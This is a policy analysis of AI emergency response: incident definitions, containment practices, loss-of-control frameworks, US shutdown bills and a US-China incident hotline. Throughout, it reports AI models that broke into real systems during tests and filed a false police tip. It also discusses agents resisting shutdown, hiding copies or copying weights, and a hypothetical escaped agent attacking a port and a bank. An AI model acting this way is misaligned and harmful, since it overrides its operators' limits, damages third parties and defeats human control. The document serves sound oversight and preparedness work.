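| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Informing the public |

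The document defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on a task or its means of human oversight. An incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the resulting actions count as instructed, and the definition does not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

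This definition is broader than the one from May, which required harm. It would cover the Claude break-ins, even though the prompts had not said which systems were off limits, because it includes implicit limits. The false police tip is less clear. Anthropic had forbidden the model to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out filling in forms, so the answer depends on whether one invented tip is "significant".

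The agencies ask companies to prepare by writing down how they will respond to defined scenarios and by automating enforcement. They say companies should also run drills, work with independent auditors, give outsiders a way to report incidents, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the companies' security. A reporting channel would help in cases like Transluce's, where an outsider sees suspicious activity first, but it could not have helped the two organizations that never noticed the Claude break-ins.

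Under the practices, companies should build the means in advance to block or terminate agents quickly, and use them during an incident. Recovery then depends on checking that containment works. OpenAI had satisfied itself of this before October 1. Companies should also notify the affected parties, the government and the public. Anthropic's July report describes the notification of affected parties and also serves as notification to the public.

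Under the practices, each company should also set its own criteria for scoring an incident's severity. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until companies share a scale, two of them could score the same event differently, and an official receiving both reports would have to work out which was worse. Fire agencies had a similar problem in 1970, when they used different names for the same equipment.

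### The task force without CISA

The White House had also formed an AI task force by November, whose mandate included AI's cybersecurity risks. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA had been missing from public discussions of the group. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, because CISA is the agency that normally deals with them.

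FEMA had no seat on the original coronavirus task force, and it was unprepared when it had to take over the response. Leaving CISA out invites a similar handover, because the government's existing plan would give CISA a major role in a severe AI incident. The White House could reply that CISA does its job with or without a seat and had just helped write the federal practices, but FEMA's experience is a reason to doubt that this is enough preparation.

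### The plan for a severe event

That plan is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which the government issued in December 2016 under a presidential directive from that July. Under the plan, the FBI leads "threat response", which means investigating the attack and pursuing whoever is behind it. CISA leads "asset response", which means helping victims protect and restore their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence, and the victim looks after its own network. If an incident also causes physical damage, such as a long blackout, the National Response Framework, which replaced the plan used in Katrina, also applies.

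The government rates each incident on a six-level scale.

| Level | Name | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unconfirmed or inconsequential |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect one of these |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on one of these |
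| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on one of these |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government, or American lives |

An incident at Level 3 or above counts as a "significant cyber incident". The agencies can then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which works somewhat like a unified command. Either officials on the National Security Council or two or more of the agencies that take part in cyber response can call for the group, so no single absent official can block it.

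CISA published a draft revision for public comment in December 2024 but had not issued a final version by mid-2025. The draft predates the incidents of 2026 by more than a year.

An AI agent that breaks into computers fits the plan's definition of a cyber incident, whether or not anybody told it to. The rest of the plan fits less well when no person is behind the attack. The FBI would have nobody to pursue except the company whose model was responsible, and CISA would need that company's help to stop the model. The company's staff might be less willing to hand over records if they feared prosecution. The plan also expects the victim to contain the damage on its own network, but during the Hugging Face break-in, it was OpenAI that could turn off the models.

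The incident would also be awkward to rate, because the scale considers the attacker's actions and intended consequences, such as stealing money or destroying data, as well as the likely effects. Nobody at Anthropic intended the Claude break-ins, and the company had trouble explaining the models' behavior. In July, it said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong and attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. Officials rating such an incident in its first hours would have to rely mainly on its effects.

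The effects can also be hard to rate. The Hugging Face break-in was probably a 1 or 2 based on the known damage to computers. But the scale also includes public confidence, and Condon calls the break-in "a now notorious incident" that raised fears that the industry was losing control, so an official could have argued for a 3.

Some AI incidents may not involve a break-in. The federal practices give the examples of agents that move physical machinery or make financial transactions without authorization. If an agent with a valid password sent thousands of payments that nobody had approved, its operator might treat it as a software failure, banks might treat it as fraud, and CISA might not consider it a cyber incident. The existing plan does not specify which agency would lead in such a case, and the British rule of assigning each risk to one department would have the same difficulty.

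### The companies' own exercises

AI companies have begun to practice for a serious incident, Axios reported on October 9 in *AI companies plot "the day after"*. These exercises can teach staff to meet a deadline such as OpenAI's 30 minutes and show whether a company's stop order works before it is needed. The incidents of 2026 also involved test contractors, victims that had noticed nothing, and government agencies whose own websites were affected. Unless those organizations take part, an exercise cannot test whether a victim's night staff know whom to call at the developer, or whether the developer knows which federal agency to notify first.

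## Proposals for national AI emergency bodies, powers and triggers

It is unclear which American official could have ordered OpenAI to pause its models in 2026. Researchers and legislators have since proposed ways to settle who would lead in an AI emergency, what would trigger a response and what officials could order. Most of these proposals are still papers or bills.

### Who would lead

In July 2025, the research institute RAND published an early plan, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which describes three gaps. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. There are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Containment may fail if an AI system gains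 control of significant resources before anyone notices, and firewalls and malware scanners may not stop it.

Anthropic took months to notice the earliest of the 2026 Claude break-ins, which confirmed the first gap. RAND's remedies include a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection and regular exercises. The main recommendations divide this work among developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes, but none puts one body in charge of an emergency. Dividing responsibility may be acceptable for preparation, but the United States learned in 2020 that picking a leader during the response causes confusion.

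British researchers have focused on missing legal powers. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. They argue that the government should work out now who would detect this, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it inspect the cloud company or force a shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites a study by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on such gaps in the British government.

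Ministers might be able to order a shutdown under the emergency powers in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, which no British government has used. But officials would have to draft the regulations while the model was spreading. They also may not have considered the case beforehand, because the national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

China already has a general emergency response system that could cover AI. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides every emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery phases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and set out ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

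*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to precautions they will take if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. For example, a developer might promise to delay a release if tests show that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues compare the proposal to fire-resistant building codes, not fire escapes. It covers prevention and early warning, so it adds little to the response phase, where command problems arise.

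Few countries seem to have gone much further. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions. But fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, and emergency response was another clear gap. Some governments may have unpublished plans, but these are of limited use to the companies that would have to follow them.

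### When to act

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten documented incidents. The result for each incident is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard". The table covers one of the ten, in which users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour.

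| Criterion | Question | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2 | Do existing rules exclude the field, as some do for military AI? | No |
| 3 | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? | No |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Yes, so assess all the images together |
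| 5 | How severe is the harm, on a scale up to 5? | 2 or 3 for one image, 4 or 5 for all of them |
| 6 | Does containing it require several countries? | Yes, so escalate |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Not needed for this result |
| 8 | Was it a near-miss that exposed a wider weakness? | Not needed for this result |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Criterion 3 applies regardless of harm because waiting for proof could be disastrous. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been escalated at this step, whatever the damage.

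The fourth criterion was decisive for the Grok images, since no single image would have been severe enough. But the result also depended on judgment. By the scale's numerical descriptions, the images reached only Level 3, because the scale had no good measure of distress or humiliation. They scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine the scores.

Five of the ten incidents ended as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the discarded cases was an alleged ricin poison plot in India, where nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding it is reasonable months later, but in the first hours of an emergency responders may see only a blackout or a failed payment system, and a procedure that starts with whether AI was the cause could stall at that step.

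The criteria also work poorly for harm that has no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The criteria would miss this harm unless it counted as an emergency, and that emergency would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track their normal fraud losses and raise an alarm when losses pass a set limit. A regulator might ignore a steady 0.07 percent but investigate a jump to 0.14. Companies would first have to measure the problem continuously and in the same way.

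Existing laws have more basic faults. In California, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to harm, which the developer may never see. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which is hard to turn into a test that a company's monitoring staff could apply. EU rules for banks and other financial firms are easier to apply because firms assess an incident by the number of clients affected, the hours of disruption, the countries involved and the money lost.

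Better thresholds would not help if nobody reported the facts. Developers usually see the danger first, but Gomez and colleagues think developers have the least incentive to report it. This is a good argument for mandatory reporting. The test was small, and the people who ran it had also written the criteria. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different verdicts.

### What to do: circuit-breakers and escalation

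Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, argues that the right response to a loss of control depends on whether an AI system is working against the responders. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, and separating them stops the problem. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately resists people's actions and adapts to them.

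He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, meaning automatic cutoffs that people can quickly reset. American stock exchanges already use them. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes without anyone deciding that there is a crisis. He recommends escalation against an adversary, in which officials authorize increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

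| Class | What it disrupts | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Kill switches, isolation, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Data centers, networks or robots on a larger scale | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power, acting with other countries |
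| 2 | Critical infrastructure across a wide area | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

OpenAI's system for stopping a training job within 35 seconds is a Class 0 circuit-breaker. Using a Class 2 circuit-breaker would itself be a catastrophe, because cutting power also cuts off water, food deliveries and medical equipment. Gruetzemacher expects it would affect billions of people. He would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control over the future, and generally would not let a machine trigger it, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

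Speed makes this difficult. An agent that attacked one computer every second would reach 35 computers before OpenAI's stop order took full effect, but 3,600 if staff took the full hour that OpenAI's alarm rule allows. A cabinet secretary who needed a briefing first would probably take longer. Gruetzemacher accepts that some events may move too fast for people to decide how to respond, and that officials may not be able to verify a threat in time to justify Class 2. He suggests that infrastructure operators may need standing instructions to shut down if they cannot reach anyone in charge. That would be dangerous, because officials can lose contact for ordinary reasons, as they did during Katrina and after the Manchester bombing.

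The division between accidents and adversaries also works only if responders can tell them apart. Anthropic had its own records and several weeks to study the Claude break-ins, yet it withdrew its first explanation of why the models had done it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, so it offers little help in deciding which kind of emergency is under way, and the rest of the response depends on that decision. It would be safer to trip the Class 0 cutoffs in either case, since they cause little disruption, and investigate afterward.

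A shutdown may not end an adversarial incident. A system could hide copies of itself on ordinary devices and restart when officials restore the network. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containing a system from neutralizing it, and warns against lifting restrictions until both are complete. Nobody has yet had to contain and neutralize an AI system that was deliberately hiding.

### Which capacities to build first

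No government can prepare for every scenario at once. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tested a way to choose between preparations without predicting which emergency will happen. They collected varied scenarios in four areas: loss of control, biological attacks, cyberattacks and the use of AI to seize power. They rated whether government capabilities would help in each scenario, whether the government could use them in time, and what harm they might do to others.

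The abilities to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules tested. Under a rule that counted only capabilities that could stop the crisis, however, mobilizing institutions qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios. Containing a model already in use qualified in 32 percent, the highest share. Coordination seems useful in many emergencies but rarely enough to end one, which fits the American experience in 2020.

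Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of the 12. If that is right, a government that built only 11 of them might still fail. The team also judged that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency without special preparation but were much less ready for a loss of control.

These results are tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities and scored each at most twice, using its own members instead of a panel of outside experts. Mengesha and colleagues offer the numbers as illustrations of the method and say they hold the ranking "lightly". The scoring rules may also favor coordination, because they reward doing some good and little harm, and meetings seldom cause harm.

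### Laws and pending bills

Two bills in the US House would go further than the reporting rules in California and the EU by letting a cabinet secretary stop a model. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | Trigger | Who decides | Power | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
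| California, in force | A critical safety incident, in most cases only after harm | The developer judges whether it must report | The state can fine a developer for not reporting but cannot stop a model | State courts |
| EU, in force | A serious incident, in most cases only after harm | The developer reports, and the European Commission decides on further steps | The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the rules or poses a serious risk | EU courts |
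| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of commerce | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | A hearing at the department, then federal courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model resists shutdown, hides from monitoring, escapes control, or unintentionally kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage | Secretary of homeland security, through CISA | Cut off users or shut the model down | A request to reconsider, then a federal appeals court |

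In Europe, a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties. Zhang and colleagues write that the code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government but exempts them from public records requests.

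The FRONTIER Act would set a general 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. It would count leaked model weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody was hurt, which would remove one of the faults that Gomez and colleagues found. However, the bill does not define loss of control. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also cover some near-misses, where luck prevented a serious incident.

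Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would come in two stages. The commerce secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would expire within 45 days unless a final order replaced it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding that the risk is imminent and would last 90 days, so the two orders could run for up to 135 days in total before any renewal. The secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding.

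The Kill Switch Act sets no expiration date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $10 million under the FRONTIER Act, which adds prison terms of up to ten years for willful violations.

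The two bills would also create a dispute over who is in charge. Under the FRONTIER Act, only one federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and even the president could not. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could argue that a shutdown order from the homeland security secretary was unenforceable. Nobody could act if the official with sole authority hesitated. The existing plan for cyber incidents does not depend on one official.

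State reporting laws might not remain in force either. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law target statutes such as California's. Under the act, reports would go to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could ask for copies. California's emergency managers, who now receive the reports directly, might have to get them from the state's attorney general.

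Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just chosen as caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before new members took their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

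Lieu was also preparing a broader safety bill, apparently called the SAFE AI Act. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that he wants federal AI rules to work like HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. HIPAA generally sets a national minimum and lets states be stricter, so a bill modeled on it would leave California more room to regulate AI than the FRONTIER Act does.

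### Vague triggers

The Kill Switch Act's trigger is very broad if read literally. It defines a loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so a customer service agent that gave out refunds too freely might qualify. Supporters can answer that any order must be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary could not shut down a model over a few refunds. That requirement would limit the worst misuse, but it would not clarify when a company has to file a report.

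The trigger may also be too narrow. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and both the Hugging Face break-in and the Claude break-ins began in tests. Yet Lieu cited such hacks in August as a reason to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). He could sensibly argue that a model is no longer in a test once it attacks a real company, but lawyers could dispute this during an emergency. Also in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the Hugging Face break-in by pushing to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

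More specific triggers, like the instrument readings that nuclear plants use, would reduce these arguments. A bill could name a few events that always count, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. Any such list will miss something, so officials would still need a general power for unforeseen cases, and other critics worry about that power.

### Abuse of the power

*Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026), a column published the day after Lieu introduced his bill, warns that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The concern is reasonable. A president's appointee could use a safety order to punish a company that had criticized the administration, and a few weeks offline might ruin a smaller firm even if it later won in court.

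The FRONTIER Act has the better safeguards. Its orders expire, the secretary has to justify them at a hearing, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. But until there is a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so a company might spend 45 days under a poorly justified order. The secretary must consult the department's new under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days, while they stay in force, would protect companies better without slowing the first response.

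A justified shutdown order could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. If a hospital uses a model to schedule surgery, shutting the model down everywhere could force the hospital to cancel operations. The Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider such disruption when they write the rules, and to consider milder steps such as slowing a model or switching users to an earlier version. Those options would work only if the hospital had already tested its backup.

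### Models that anyone can download

No order can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. RAND identified such downloadable models as a problem for detection, and they are a worse problem for shutdown because the developer can't turn off the downloaded copies. In August, Lieu based his case for urgency on closed models, which run on the developer's own computers. His bill would work best on those models.

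An order under the FRONTIER Act could still help. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly works with the developer, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights, and it could be hard to enforce against foreign developers.

Large models also need powerful computers, so officials could ask cloud companies to cut off anyone running a dangerous model. That might stop thousands of copies working together, but it would probably not stop a few copies on privately owned machines. Orders under the FRONTIER Act apply to developers, and orders under the Kill Switch Act apply to companies that sell access to their models. Neither bill clearly lets an official order a cloud company to disconnect a customer who is running someone else's model.

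## Hotlines and cross-border coordination

An American shutdown order would have little force over a developer in China or a data center in Malaysia. If an AI emergency crosses borders, each government has to reach people in other governments who can act, and then persuade them to do so. A hotline carries messages quickly between people both governments have chosen beforehand, but it doesn't let either government give the other orders.

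### The link between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. During the crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger, and *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) quotes the ambassador's later recollection that his staff could only pray the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

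The link began as a teletype circuit, though people often picture a red telephone. Each government wrote in its own language, and the written messages gave translators time to work and left an exact record. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they would probably discover a fault before anyone needed the line.

The link proved useful during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that US aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was joining the war. In 1979, President Carter used the link to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the invasion continued. A hotline can correct a mistaken belief about what the other side is doing, but it is much less useful for stopping a deliberate action.

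A 1971 agreement added rules on what to report. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a hotline in 1998 and added a defense line in 2008. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which then landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. For hours, Chinese officials did not take American diplomats' calls. In February 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart right after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. China refused, and its defense ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

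The equipment was not the problem in either case. Chinese officials may be reluctant to talk before the leadership has decided on a position. Some Chinese analysts also compare crisis lines to seat belts that encourage reckless driving, because the lines might make American forces more willing to operate near China.

The defense line has sometimes worked. Ruhl cites reports that in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack, General Mark Milley used the line to assure his counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl admits that the effectiveness of hotlines is hard to judge, since most of the messages are classified and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the line.

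### The agreement of September 2026

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026. The two sides kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, which probably made agreement easier.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The White House announced it late on September 25 in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own statement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. They are nearly identical, but the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". The White House also says the two countries'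 new dialogue on the subject would next meet "by" November, while China says "in" November.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's text doesn't use the term. The difference matters little as long as both governments mean AI in general, but a Chinese official who took the American term literally might think the channel was only for systems far smarter than people.

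More seriously, neither passage defines an incident. The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) says the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wanted equal treatment so that the United States could not set the threshold alone.

Huxiu connects the agreement to a CNN report about a near miss that spring. During the war with Iran, a US military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected the report. Neither government has linked the episode to the channel, and the main evidence for a link is that the talks began two days after CNN published its story. An AI incident channel probably would not have helped, because the people planning the operation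 did not know they had an AI incident until the senior analyst stepped in.

### What happened in November

On November 10, Bessent said that the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

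Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither China's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the channel.

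On November 24, a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as due that month, so it is unclear whether the dialogue took place or whether anyone can use the channel yet. Officials may have held a session in Shenzhen without announcing it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Designing the channel

Ruhl, who works at the philanthropic organization Founders Pledge, suggested in 2024 that the two countries either build a dedicated AI line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing ones. He wanted a written agreement, like the one from 1971, that would cover both civilian and military systems. It could also require advance notice of major training runs and new military uses of AI. The two countries would find that requirement harder to accept, since it would reveal their plans even when nothing had gone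 wrong.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an early October post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, came closer to the practical questions. It said China and the United States needed first to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. A penalty is hard to imagine between two governments that accept no common judge, but the other items would make the channel much more useful.

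Neither proposal says much about staffing or testing. The following table fills those gaps with one possible design, based on older US-Soviet arrangements.

| Question | Older practice | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| What must each side report? | Unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation | A short list, such as an agent attacking computers in the other country, or a model copying itself beyond its developer's control |
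| Who answers? | Since 1988, nuclear risk reduction centers with staff on duty day and night | A duty officer who can confirm receipt without asking permission |
| Who supports them? | Translators and military officers | Engineers who can read computer records and reach developers and cloud companies at night |
| How does the recipient know who sent the message? | Encrypted text, with keys delivered through embassies | Encrypted text with a digital signature, because software can imitate an official's voice |
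| How often do they test it? | Every hour | A daily test message and two joint exercises a year |

A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that the message is true. To check that, engineers on both sides would need evidence they could compare, such as the addresses of the attacking servers and hashes of any malicious files. Neither side would have to hand over the files themselves, as in GIFCT's system.

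The nuclear centers also offer a precedent for computer emergencies. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use them for messages about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny any involvement.

Regular use of a hotline may matter as much as its design. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine messages about small incidents would give duty officers practice and make a call less likely to look like an accusation.

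### An attack seen from both sides

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a customer's project and rents servers in China and Virginia. The model that directs it runs on an American developer's computers. The agent attacks an American port from the Chinese servers and a Chinese bank from the Virginia servers, so each government first sees an attack coming from the other's territory. The times are invented and assume that the channel works well.

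| Minute | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The port's cargo system fails | The bank's payment system fails |
| 20 | Analysts trace the attack to servers in China and suspect an AI agent | Analysts trace the attack to servers in Virginia |
| 35 | The duty officer reports the attack, lists the servers' addresses, and asks China to disconnect them and save their records | |
| 40 | | The duty officer confirms receipt |
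| 60 | | China replies that a bank is under attack from Virginia, and sends addresses and file hashes |
| 70 | Engineers find matching files at the port | |
| 85 | The developer identifies the customer's account and cuts off the agent | A cloud company disconnects the servers in China |
| 100 | The United States reports what the developer found and says the servers in Virginia are also offline | China confirms that the attack on the bank has stopped |

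The first message should leave open who was responsible for the attack. If it made an accusation at minute 35, the Chinese duty officer would probably ask superiors for instructions before replying, and the Americans might take the silence as a sign of guilt. If China confirms receipt at minute 40, it commits to nothing but lets the Americans know that somebody is looking into the attack.

The matching files suggest that the same attacker hit the port and the bank. Either government could still be behind the attacks, since it could have released the agent and damaged one of its own companies as cover. Disconnecting the servers and sharing the records would be more convincing than a denial. If the agent had written different code for each target, the hashes would not match, and the engineers would have to compare how the attacks worked.

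The hotline would do little to limit the first wave of damage. At one computer per second, the agent would reach 2,100 computers before the first message and 5,100 before the developer cut it off after 85 minutes. The hotline could stop either government from retaliating against the other during that time. Containment would depend on the developer and the cloud companies, or on the cloud companies alone if the agent ran on a downloaded model.

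### Why governments might not call

Neither the United States nor China seems to have a single office in charge of AI emergencies. According to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, China's commerce ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue within their trade talks. Both are senior enough to make an agreement, but neither runs a technical emergency service. In the United States, the Pentagon is responsible for the defense hotline and CISA helps victims of cyberattacks, but the White House task force on AI apparently left CISA out. China's national emergency plan covers AI security incidents, but Huxiu reported in September that China had not clearly said who would answer the new hotline.

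The two militaries may end up with arrangements separate from the AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. If an AI-controlled drone strayed toward a Chinese ship, officers might reasonably use the military line while civilian officials used the AI channel. Their messages could contradict each other, as the NRC's and the state experts' advice did at Three Mile Island.

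Reporting an incident also gives information to a rival. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argue that AI safety talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Americans to talk, but it also gives China a reason to say less. A warning that a model escaped through a particular flaw could show the other side how to exploit that flaw before anyone has repaired it. The first notice could omit the flaw and cover only the effects, the servers involved and the help needed.

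Governments also cannot report what companies have not told them. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in only in August, so no hotline could have carried a warning before then. Even the 72-hour reporting deadline in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be far too long for the port and the bank. The duty officers would need night-time contacts at every major developer, including companies that had never had an incident.

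### Beyond two countries

A hotline between Washington and Beijing doesn't include other countries. If the same agent had also attacked a hospital in Brazil, nothing in the published agreement would require either government to tell Brazil.

Other fields have broader duties to notify. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, countries adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The International Atomic Energy Agency passes on the reports and can offer help, but it cannot take over a reactor or order an evacuation.

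Countries must report an event to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that it may be an international health emergency. The organization can also ask a government about reports from other sources. A similar power would be useful in AI emergencies because a victim or an outside researcher may notice an attack first. But the organization's emergency recommendations are not binding, and the United States left it in January 2026.

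The United Nations has kept a voluntary directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyberattacks since 2024. More than 100 countries have joined, and periodic test messages check whether the contacts respond. This is probably the easiest arrangement to extend to AI incidents, though joining does not oblige a country to report incidents or take any other action. Nine countries and the European Union founded a separate network of government AI institutes in 2024 to work on testing models. China was not a founding member, and the network has no emergency powers.

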